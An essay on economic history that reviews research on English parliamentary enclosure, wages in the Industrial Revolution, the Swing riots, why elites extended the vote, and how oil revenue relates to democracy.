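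*Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) distinguishes these common arable fields from two other kinds of common land. On the common meadows, individuals cut hay from their own plots before the animals came in. The common, or "waste", was grassland, heath, fen or moor used as permanent grazing. It belonged to the lord of the manor, but people with common rights could pasture animals there and sometimes dig peat or cut gorse for fuel.

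These rights came with land in the open fields or with particular houses, known as common-right cottages, so not everyone in the village had them. The manor court limited the number of animals to prevent overgrazing. A cottage typically carried the right to graze two cows and six to ten sheep, while a farmer might be allowed one cow for every 30 acres he held in the fields.

### Enclosure before Parliament

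Landowners had been enclosing land for centuries before they turned to Parliament. If they all agreed, which was easiest where there were few of them, they could exchange strips until each had a compact farm. Otherwise they fenced off what they could. In Elmstone Hardwicke, Gloucestershire, for example, one farm had enclosed 72% of its land by 1838 but still had the rest in the open fields and commons (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024, *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*).

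In the late fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, some landlords forcibly evicted whole villages to make room for sheep, and Tudor governments passed laws against such evictions from 1489 onwards.

Parliamentary enclosure is much better documented. Heldring and colleagues count 5,383 acts covering about 6.8 million acres, or a fifth of England. Formal agreements outside Parliament may have added another 1.8 million acres. The original extent of common land is less certain. Shaw-Taylor puts it at perhaps half of England and Wales in 1500. In *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, Clark and Clark (2001) use a sample of charity-owned land to estimate that it was only a third of England in 1500 and 27% in 1600. Their estimate would mean that Parliament enclosed most of the common land remaining in 1600, while Shaw-Taylor's higher figure would mean that landowners had already enclosed a great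 deal by methods that left few records.

### From petition to fence

The landowners of a parish, a local unit that usually matched a village, began an enclosure by hiring a lawyer to draft a bill, holding a public meeting and fixing the petition to the church door on three Sundays in summer. They also sent Parliament a list of all the landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner supported the enclosure, opposed it or was neutral.

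Parliament measured consent to enclosure by the value of the land each owner held, not by the number of owners. It set no official threshold before 1836, but the usual requirement was said to be three quarters or four fifths. Suppose three people own 810 acres of a 1,000-acre parish where all the land is equally good, and 37 others own the remaining 190 acres, about five acres each. The three can meet either requirement even if the other 37 all object. Parliament did not count the consent of people who owned no land.

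A committee of members of Parliament (MPs), usually from the same county and its neighbours, then checked the bill against a long list of legal requirements and heard objections. The petition from Meldreth, a village in Cambridgeshire, arrived on 16 December 1812, and both of the county's MPs joined the committee. The bill faced a challenge because some of the land was mixed up with land in neighbouring parishes. On 3 June 1813, the committee reported that the bill met all the requirements. About a fifth of all enclosure bills failed, often because of procedural mistakes.

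If the bill passed, commissioners took over. There were usually three, and the bill named them, so its promoters had a large say in who they were. A surveyor mapped the parish, and the commissioners held meetings where people had to claim and prove their rights. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a court. The commissioners then published their award, which laid out new roads and gave each recognised owner a compact piece of land, called an allotment, that nobody else had the right to use. After the award, the owners could put up their fences. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and made their award in August 1785.

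Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire kept its medieval layout almost intact until enclosure. It had three open fields, meadows by the river, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and common hills to the south. Enclosure turned all of this into private farms, and three families ended up with 63% of the parish. Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, William Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby had pushed for the enclosure. The Upplebys owned the tithes, a right to a tenth of the parish's produce, and received extra land for giving them up. The 63% doesn't show how much the three families gained, because they were already large landowners and gave up valuable rights in exchange.

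### Documents, money and seats in Parliament

Anyone with a claim could bring it to the commissioners, but some claims were much easier to prove. A landowner had deeds, while a cottager whose family had always cut turf on the heath might have only his neighbours' word. Not every customary use counted as a right. In *The Village Labourer*, Hammond and Hammond (1911) thought that many small owners lacked the courage or the knowledge to put their case.

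Compensation for a valid claim went to the property's owner, who was not always the person who used the common. Shaw-Taylor found that labourers in the Buckinghamshire village of Weston Turville rented between 13% and 18% of the common-right cottages in 1798 but owned only 2% or 3%. When enclosure abolished the rights, most of these families lost their grazing, and their landlords received the land.

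Owners also had to pay for the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, the roads and the fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an average of at least £12 an acre. At £12 an acre, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240, almost five times such a farm's annual earnings, and he needed the money at once. Small plots also cost more per acre to fence. A square plot of one acre needs about 280 yards of fencing, while a square plot of 100 acres needs about 2,800 yards, a tenth as much per acre. A small owner who could not borrow might have to sell his allotment to a larger one.

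Fewer than one person in ten could vote for the MPs who judged the bills, and about 85% of elections were uncontested. Some MPs had a direct interest. Sir Charles Mordaunt represented Warwickshire for 40 years, and the first enclosure act proposed in his time was for a village where he was lord of the manor. But the historian William Tate, who studied the behaviour of MPs in detail, concluded that they did not systematically promote enclosures of their own estates. He also found the commissioners scrupulous, and most historians since have agreed that there was little corruption. Even without corruption, the procedure favoured large owners, because it weighed consent by property, compensated only rights that people could prove, and required payment in advance.

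### Why rents rose

Landowners paid for enclosure because they expected higher rents, and contemporaries often claimed that rents doubled. McCloskey took this as a sign that farming had become more efficient. If a farmer pays the same wages and sells at the same prices as before, but can afford twice the rent, he must be getting more out of his land, labour and equipment. The gain in productivity is then

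growth in productivity = land's share of income × growth in rent

If land receives 30% of income and enclosure doubles rents, productivity rises by 30%. McCloskey reached this figure in 1989, though she thought the gain might be as low as 6.5%. In 1972 she had estimated only 7%.

The formula works only if the old rents matched what the land was worth. If landlords had been charging too little, they could have doubled the rent without any improvement in farming. Robert Allen examined this possibility in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures* (1982), using 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had described on his tours of England around 1770. For each farm, Allen calculated the revenue left after all costs other than land, including a wage for the farmer's own family, and compared this surplus with the rent.

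| Pounds per acre | Open farms (27) | Partly open farms (45) | Enclosed farms (159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Rent | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Tithes and taxes | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Left to the farmer | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Landlords took about a third of the surplus on open farms, where farmers kept more than half, and about two thirds on enclosed farms. Almost every enclosure act cancelled the existing leases, so landlords could negotiate new rents straight away.

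The acreages in the first row leave out the commons, which open farms used more, and this makes enclosed farms look much less productive by comparison. When Allen adjusted for common rights, rainfall and warmth, the difference in efficiency was no longer statistically significant. Wheat yields were also similar, at 24.5 bushels an acre on open farms and 22.5 on enclosed ones. He concluded that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners.

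Allen could only guess why rents on open farms had been so low. Some leases may have run for a long time at customary rates. Farmers may also have bargained as a group, because a landlord who wanted a new crop rotation in an open field needed their cooperation and had to let them keep part of the gain. After enclosure, each tenant bargained with the landlord individually.

This evidence has some weaknesses. Allen compared different farms at one point in time and did not observe any rent rising. In his data, rents per acre were no higher on enclosed farms than on open ones, so he inferred the transfer from what farmers on open land could have paid. His sample of 231 farms included only 27 fully open ones and none on heavy clay, where enclosure may have helped most by allowing better drainage or a switch to pasture. Young chose many of the farms after meeting their landlords at the York races.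 He strongly supported enclosure, though, so any bias on his part should have favoured the enclosed farms.

In his later book *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, Allen argued that small farmers in the open fields had achieved much of the growth in productivity since the Middle Ages. In his view, the large farms that replaced them enriched landowners but did little for consumers, workers or farmers.

### A test based on failed bills

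Heldring and colleagues think comparisons like Allen's understate the gains. Landowners who had already enclosed most of their parish had less reason to pay for an act. A parish without an act might therefore have high yields because much of its land was already enclosed.

To get around this, Heldring and colleagues used an element of chance in the process. Committees of local MPs had a lot of discretion over how strictly to apply the rules, so whether a parish's bill passed depended partly on which MPs judged it. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions that had succeeded in the 350 nearest parishes, leaving out the parish itself so that its own merits could not affect the figure. They then used this success rate to predict which parishes would enclose, and compared wheat yields and landholdings around 1836 using only that prediction.

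The method works if the strictness of the MPs affected harvests only by making enclosure more or less likely. Nobody can prove that, but the success rate was unrelated to a parish's tax payments in 1525, its suitability for wheat or its number of prosperous farmers around 1700.

Heldring and colleagues report that parliamentary enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. They measured yields in logarithms, so their estimate of 0.45 corresponds to an increase of about 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 128%. The Gini coefficient for the value of land, which averaged 0.74, rose by 0.22. It covers people who owned or rented land, but not labourers who had none. The yield result appears in the 2021 first draft, the 2022 working paper and the 2024 version.

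The estimate applies to parishes whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament, and these had more to gain than most. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues estimate that the effect on yields is 75% to 78% smaller, or roughly 10%. The result hardly changes when they exclude up to about 100 of a parish's nearest neighbours, but it falls to zero when they exclude more. This could be because parishes further away had different MPs, or because the method picks up something else that nearby parishes had in common.

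They also followed the rents of individual charity-owned plots over time, which avoids comparing different farms at one moment. Enclosure raised these rents by about a quarter. By McCloskey's formula, that implies a productivity gain of 7.5%, far less than a doubling of rents would imply. Allen's objection still applies, since a landlord could have raised the rent without any improvement in the land.

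Enclosure therefore probably raised output, modestly in most places and perhaps a great deal in some. Enclosed parishes had better roads, and their farmers grew more turnips and more often used a four-crop rotation that needed no fallow year. But higher yields do not refute Allen's claim about who benefited, because landlords could still take most of a larger harvest. Heldring and colleagues also found that landholding became more concentrated.

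Owners could also borrow against land that had become fully private. Ifergane, Ray and colleagues found in *Land Reforms in Developing Financial Markets* (2026) that enclosing common waste led to more bankruptcies, mostly in industrial trades that were short of cash, while enclosing open fields led to fewer.

### What labourers had to lose

Some supporters of enclosure wanted labourers to depend more on wages. A family with a cow on the common could turn down badly paid work, at least for a while. John Bishton, who reported on Shropshire for the Board of Agriculture in 1794, expected that without commons labourers would work every day of the year.

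Humphries (1990) estimated what such families lost by valuing common rights and their products at market prices, or at the price of similar goods where nobody traded them. Women and children did most of the work on the commons, so enclosure made the whole family more dependent on the man's wage. J. M. Neeson argued in *Commoners* (1993) that milk, fuel and gleaned grain (the ears left behind after the harvest) had kept many cottagers and labourers partly independent.

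Allen estimated that farmers around 1770 paid about 6 shillings a year more for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep. This premium is evidence against the theory that villagers had overgrazed the commons until they were worthless. A common-right cottage in Weston Turville came with grazing for two cows, a bullock and six sheep. At Allen's price, the sheep grazing alone was worth 36 shillings a year, or about five weeks' pay for a labourer earning 7 shillings a week. The cattle grazing would have added a good deal more. But a cow cost about £5, over three months' wages, so a poor family could have had the right and been unable to use it.

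A small allotment was often poor compensation for enclosure. According to *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, even commoners who received some land were usually worse off, and a household that wanted to go on keeping cows needed access to a bull. Villages had shared a bull before enclosure, and few cottagers could feed one of their own.

Shaw-Taylor accepts that some families suffered but doubts that many did. He traced the owners and tenants of common-right property in several villages and identified their occupations. In Weston Turville, labourers made up 64% of the men, but more than 80% of their households had no common-right cottage. Farmers rented 69% of the common-right cottages, and some held as many as five. From this and similar cases, he concludes that about 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence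 of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002), which covers ten settlements in the south and east Midlands, likewise finds that most labourers had no common rights to lose.

Clark and Clark add that most common land in 1600 was closed to people without formal rights. They estimate that waste open to the landless poor made up only 4% of England's land and was mostly of little value. The Foundation for Common Land's *Origins of Common Land* puts manorial waste at about 10% in the mid-eighteenth century, but this includes waste where only recognised commoners could graze their animals.

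These findings conflict less than they seem to. Humphries and Neeson focus mainly on what the commons were worth to the people who used them, while Shaw-Taylor counts how many labourers had a legal right to use them. A cow could be worth a great deal to a family even if only one labouring family in seven could keep one. The records of owners and tenants also omit informal uses, such as gathering gorse on a heath where nobody objected, and even poor land can supply a lot of fuel. Gleaning did not depend on having a common-right cottage, and it continued in many villages after enclosure.

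Historians also disagree partly because they studied different places. Shaw-Taylor's villages lie in arable country, which had comparatively little uncultivated common land. Labourers near a fen, forest or moor may have had more to lose from enclosure. For the Midlands, his evidence on grazing is stronger than that of earlier historians, because he checked who held the rights and they had mostly assumed it.

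### Marx and people with only their labour to sell

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described enclosure acts as "decrees by which the landowners grant themselves the people's land as private property". He argued that enclosure drove country people off the land and supplied the factories with a class of workers who owned nothing and had to sell their labour to live.

If most labourers in the Midlands already had no common rights in the 1790s, parliamentary enclosure cannot have created this class there. But Marx dated the process from the late fifteenth century and included the Tudor evictions, so evidence from the 1790s tests only the last stage of his account. Shaw-Taylor accepts that more labourers may have had common rights in earlier centuries, but he knows of no positive evidence that they did.

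Marx's claim fits small owners better than it fits labourers. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues cite earlier work on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed parishes. Some who sold their land probably became tenants or tradesmen, but others would have become labourers.

Heldring and colleagues used the 1851 census to find out where people from enclosed parishes went. These parishes were 3 percentage points more likely than others to be among the main sources of migrants to the industrial north, compared with an average of 5%. Proximity may explain this apparent support for Marx, since people rarely moved far and enclosure by act was more common in the north and the Midlands, close to the new industrial towns. Migrants from enclosed parishes were also no more likely than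 other migrants to work in manufacturing.

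## Factory owners, workers and the vote in Britain

Enclosure helped landlords collect more rent, but rent was becoming a smaller part of Britain's income. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that land's share of national income fell from about 22% in 1770 to 10% in 1860. Real rents still rose slowly for most of that time, but the income of people who owned mills, machines, houses and, later, railways grew much faster.

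A family could afford a spinning wheel to use at home, but a steam engine and the machines it drove cost far more than a worker could save. Like the ox team in early farming villages, they were assets most households could not afford, so spinners and later weavers went to work for wages in someone else's factory. The owner kept the sales revenue left after paying for wages, materials and other costs.

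Factory owners gained political power more slowly than wealth. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. The Corn Laws restricted grain imports until 1846, which kept bread expensive and supported landowners' rents.

### Output rose faster than wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, described an England where industrialists grew rich while workers stayed poor. Allen named the period after him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages (what a wage can buy) by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The growth rates for shorter periods show when this changed:

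| Period | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wages, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth. The labour share fell from about 60% to about half, then returned to its earlier level around 1900. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

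These profits include income from housing and railways, so factory owners did not receive all of them. Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages and land rent from national income, so any error in the wage figures carries over into the profit figures.

### Why owners gained first

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. Suppose a town has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and an improvement lets each weaver mind two looms. The loom owners now need only 50 weavers. Weavers compete for jobs, wages stay low and the owners take the gain. They spend part of it on more looms, and once the town has more than 200 looms, they have to compete for weavers.

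Allen's model has the form

Y = f(AL, K, T)

where Y is national output, L the number of workers, A the efficiency of each worker, K capital and T land. A rise in A has the same effect as a rise in the number of workers, so capital becomes scarce relative to labour. How much its owners gain depends on how easily employers can use labour instead. Allen estimates that around 1810 it was hard: if labour became 10% dearer relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more capital per worker. Few industries had a choice of machinery, and every new job in a growing town also required housing and infrastructure.

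Workers saved almost nothing on average, so investment depended on the income of owners:

investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × land share) × national income

Investment is about 7% of national income if profits and land rents each make up 20% of that income, and about 9% if profits make up 40% and land rents 10%. The higher profits thus paid for the machines and houses that eventually ended the shortage.

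When Allen ran the model with productivity growing only at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he held the population constant, wages nearly kept up with output, because owners had no extra people to equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, while wages were rising, so population growth alone can't explain the pause.

The model reproduces the timing of the turn, although Allen fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860. It contains no unions, strikes or elections, so it shows that investment could have ended the pause without them, but not that they had no effect.

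### How far workers fell behind

Allen's wage figures come mainly from Charles Feinstein, who divided the average earnings of manual workers by the cost of living. Gregory Clark used a different price index and found faster wage growth. He also estimated slower growth in national income and concluded that workers had gained more than owners.

Allen rejects both changes. Clark's estimate of income in 1801 relies on rents from new leases, which were higher than average rents because prices were rising. Allen also points out that wages pause in Clark's own series, though less sharply, and that the model works almost as well with Clark's wages as with Feinstein's.

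In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) accepts that wages bought little more but disputes that owners took the difference, arguing that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver always receives half the price of his cloth. If he makes 40% more cloth but its price falls relative to that of bread, he may be able to buy hardly any more bread, even though the mill owner's share is still half. Much of the gain then goes to whoever buys the cloth.

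Allen had checked whether price changes could explain his result. In current prices, labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The drop is modest, and the data are too rough to settle the disagreement. The evidence that the buying power of wages stagnated is stronger than the evidence that income moved from workers to factory owners.

### Why wages caught up

Some historians attribute the pause and its end to events outside the factories. War and bad harvests made food expensive early in the century, the Corn Laws kept it expensive, and cheap American grain arrived after 1870. Allen thinks these events mattered less than investment, because his model reproduces the main trends without them.

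*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, puts more weight on the kind of technology and on workers' power. Suppose ten workers make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets two of them make the same number. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 50. But if a third worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages. Wages tend to rise when technology also creates new tasks that employers need people to do. Acemoglu and Johnson think the railways did this by employing drivers, guards, clerks and mechanics, and by creating work in other industries.

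Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks are not enough if workers can't bargain for a share of what they produce. British law banned most union activity until 1824, and until 1875 a worker who left before his contract ended could go to prison. They argue that the gains spread more widely once workers had organised and won political rights. They also argue that people with power choose which technologies to develop, so machines that mainly replace workers are not inevitable.

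Critics object that nobody can reliably predict which inventions will create work. Mechanical spinning, for example, put hand spinners out of work, but cheap yarn kept handloom weavers busy for a generation, until power looms replaced them too. The argument about power also risks being circular, like Brenner's account of serfdom, unless there is evidence of workers' strength besides their rising wages.

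Investment and new tasks are more likely causes of the first rise in wages than unions or votes. Real wages were already growing between 1830 and 1860, when unions were weak and few workers could vote. The factory laws of 1833 and 1847 limited working hours for children, teenagers and women but did not set wages. Unions and votes more plausibly help explain the years after 1860, when wages grew faster than output.

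### Workers whom employers could not replace

A mill owner needed workers every day. If he had borrowed £20,000 at 5%, he owed about £19 a week in interest whether or not his machines ran, so a strike could soon become expensive. He could easily replace one weaver, but not all of them at once. Workers therefore had bargaining power if they acted together and could keep others from taking their places. The factory made it easier for them to act together by bringing hundreds of them into one building.

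Skilled workers had the strongest bargaining position, so owners had a reason to look for ways to do without them. The men who operated large spinning machines called mules were well organised and struck repeatedly. After a strike in the 1820s, manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts to develop a mule that needed less skill to run. He succeeded, but the spinners remained well paid and unionised for decades, partly because owners still relied on them to supervise their assistants.

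Farm labourers in southern England had less bargaining power, because a farmer who owned a threshing machine had little to fear from a winter strike by threshers. Threshing, the work of beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of labourers' winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, and the unrest spread across much of the country. Rioters also burned barns and haystacks and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

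Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots, although they had not been more violent before 1830.

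By this method, each additional machine led to more than six additional riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally because the records miss most of the machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a machine had advertised one, so each recorded machine probably represents several unrecorded ones.

The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was also stronger where more of the land had been enclosed, perhaps because labourers there had less to fall back on. These two comparisons don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

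The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that for decades afterward, farmers and inventors in the affected areas were slower to adopt and patent new technology. The published article's conclusions do not include this finding.

### Why an elite might give up votes

Labourers could threaten property even when employers no longer needed them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) modelled how such a threat can lead a ruling elite to extend the right to vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the paper in its background to the economics prize that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson shared.

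To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a country has 90 poor people who earn £10 a year each and 10 rich people who earn £110 each. Only the rich can vote, and they don't tax themselves. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. Occasionally a war or a slump gives them the chance, and a revolution would then succeed.

1. **The poor compare revolution with the present.** Total income is £2,000. A revolution destroys 40% of it for good, and the poor share the remaining £1,200, or about £13.33 each a year. This is more than £10, so they will revolt unless the rich offer something better.

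2. **The rich offer money.** The highest workable tax is 50%, because above that people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach. If the government shares out the revenue equally, everyone receives £10. A poor person then has £15, which is more than a revolution would bring.

3. **The poor doubt that the payments will last.** Once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to continue. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of 50, they will receive £15 in that year and £10 in the other 49, an average of £10.10. They would do better to revolt while they can.

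4. **The rich give up control of the tax.** If everyone can vote, the poor are the majority and can set the tax at 50% every year. They now expect £15 a year and have no reason to revolt. The rich keep £65 each, whereas a revolution would leave them nothing.

If the poor could threaten revolution in four years out of five, the rich would have to pay them so often that they could count on about £14 a year. The rich could then keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its strong labour movement, introduced a welfare state before full democracy. Cases in between are less clear, because the poor may accept a temporary payment if they expect to get the vote at the next crisis.

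The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. But Acemoglu and Robinson themselves note that France gave all men the vote in 1849 and took it from 2.8 million of them a year later. The model also leaves out the difficulty of organising a revolution when each person would rather let others take the risk.

### The riots and the election of 1831

The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to the growing industrial cities and the vote to more people with property. Earl Grey, the prime minister and leader of the reform-minded Whigs, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". His bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301 in March 1831, and he then called an election that became almost a referendum on reform.

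In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the Swing riots to test whether fear had influenced the result. Most of the riots fell between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and looked at the share of seats won there by the Whigs and their Radical allies, which averaged 43% in 1830 and 57% in 1831.

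It rose more in places with more riots nearby. In the simplest calculation, the riots account for about half of the national increase. Rioters might have been more active where people already favoured reform, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots in each area from its travel time to Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began. This method gives larger estimates of the riots' effect, which could account for the whole increase. Places near Kent may have differed from the rest of England in other ways that affected the vote, though the riots do not predict the result of the election held before most of them.

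This is good evidence that riots frightened voters into supporting reform, but it covers only one step in the bill's passage. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831 and passed it only in 1832, after there was unrest in the cities and the king had promised to appoint new lords if necessary.

The Act also fits the model poorly because the rioters did not get the vote. In towns, the vote went to householders with property worth £10 a year, and in the counties to tenants who paid £50. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters can't guarantee them anything. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have wanted to separate the radical leaders from the poor, which would make the Act a way to avoid redistribution.

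The 1867 reform is a better match. It followed riots in London's Hyde Park and made workers the majority of voters in all urban constituencies. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar patterns in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

### Other reasons for reform

Parties could also hope to gain votes from reform. The Whigs had wanted a limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the vote of March 1831 in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important role. Some MPs also voted out of self-interest, especially if their county stood to gain seats.

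The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill and then, in 1867, passed a more radical one. This looks like an attempt to win over the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because the Act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and tried to shape it to their advantage. But Disraeli may have expected to win that election even though his party lost it.

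Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, explain why elites might extend the vote even without a threat from the lower classes. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving favours to small groups. With a large electorate, they do better by promising things that benefit many people at once, such as clean water. Members of the elite who received few favours could therefore gain from a wider franchise. This may help to explain why the elite was divided, but the elite would have had less reason to welcome voters who wanted to tax it.

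Ideas about equality probably mattered too, though Acemoglu and Robinson point out that these ideas had circulated in Europe for decades before most of the reforms.

### What changed after workers could vote

British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the rich paid a growing share. Some of the increase paid for the First World War and its debts. Between 1906 and 1914, Liberal governments introduced state pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini coefficient of income rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. These figures are uncertain, and Feinstein disputed that inequality rose and fell in this way.

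Pensions and social insurance came too late to explain the fall in inequality before 1901. Schooling is a more likely link between the vote and wages. An act of 1870 committed the government to education for all, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% by 1900. The larger number of skilled workers probably helped to reduce inequality. Voters wanted schools, but so did employers, who increasingly needed clerks and mechanics who could read.

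## Oil states, whose revenue needs few workers

A Victorian mill owner lost money whenever his workers stayed away. An oil exporter also needs workers, but very few relative to its revenue. Suppose a state company pumps a million barrels a day, spends $10 on each and sells it for $70. That leaves a surplus of about $22 billion a year. If 10,000 people run the wells, pipelines and port for $100,000 a year each, the company could double their pay and still keep more than 95% of the surplus.

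Oil is also easier to control than barley. It usually leaves a country through a few pipelines and ports, where meters record the volume, and the government can save the proceeds for decades. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on such revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, contrasts oil with farm exports, which generally yield little rent, earn money for private growers rather than the state, and employ far more people. These features have made oil states the model for the "intelligence curse", the fear that AI could free governments from needing their people.

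A small workforce can still be powerful. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the shah. His government could afford higher wages, but the strikers' demands had become political.

### How oil money could keep a ruler in power

According to the best-known theory, a ruler with oil can leave people untaxed, and they may then care less about how he spends the revenue. Parliaments in England and France gained influence partly because kings needed money from their subjects. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. But another political scientist, John Waterbury, saw little evidence that taxes had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the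 countryside, but the rebels had not asked for elections.

Rulers can also buy support. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. Officially, the gift marked two national anniversaries. Over the next two months, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits.

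A third possibility is that oil pays for repression. The Saudi package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. In the Republic of Congo, the government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a presidential guard. The shah also spent much of Iran's oil money on his armed forces, but he was still overthrown.

Ross also considers whether a government with plenty of money crowds out organisations that could oppose it, and whether oil-based growth draws few people into the industrial and service jobs that give workers skills and bargaining power. All these mechanisms can operate at once, but some are worse for citizens than others. Low taxes and government salaries leave citizens better off, at least materially, while a larger police force may not.

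### What a comparison of countries found

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Each country had a democracy score from 0 to 10 for every year, based on how its leaders gained office and what limited their power. In simplified form, the equation was

democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log income + b₄ × Muslim share + b₅ × OECD + b₆ × earlier democracy + year effect

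Here "oil" means fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, "minerals" means exports of ores and metals, and "OECD" means membership in a group of mostly rich industrial countries. Each is measured five years before the score it helps predict.

The estimate for b₁ was −0.035. In the 1990s, fuel exports were about 45% of GDP in Kuwait, Angola and Nigeria, which corresponds to a score about 1.5 points lower. The higher income that oil brings offsets part of that reduction. For a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the equation predicts a net loss of 0.93 points. At an average income of $8,000, the predicted loss is 0.16 points.

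Exports of food and other farm products were not linked to less democracy, which fits the idea that rent and employment matter. The link between oil and less democracy also held outside the Middle East, although it became about 60% smaller when Ross allowed for a separate effect of being on the Arabian Peninsula.

The evidence on the mechanisms is much thinner. If oil works through low taxes, holding taxes constant should weaken the link between oil and autocracy. Doing so weakened the link by 17%, while holding government consumption constant weakened it by 7% and military spending by 6%, so most of the link remained unexplained. Taxes were also no longer linked to democracy after two or three years. Oil exporters did not have unusually many soldiers, and holding that number constant made the link between oil and autocracy slightly stronger, the opposite of what the repression theory predicts.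 Ross calls these tests suggestive.

Only 2,183 of a possible 3,752 observations were usable, and autocracies are more likely than democracies to publish incomplete figures. More seriously, Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves over time.

### Following countries over time

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) mainly compares each country with itself over time. A country with few other industries will look heavily reliant on oil, and whatever held those industries back may also have held back democracy. Comparing a country with itself removes such influences if they are permanent.

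They assembled data on 163 countries, going back to 1800 where possible, and found no general harm to democracy. In their main calculation, higher oil income was even associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined, one by one, 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource revenue rose, democracy tended to decline in eight and to increase in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

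Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Countries produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries the data cover. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person (in 2007 prices) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

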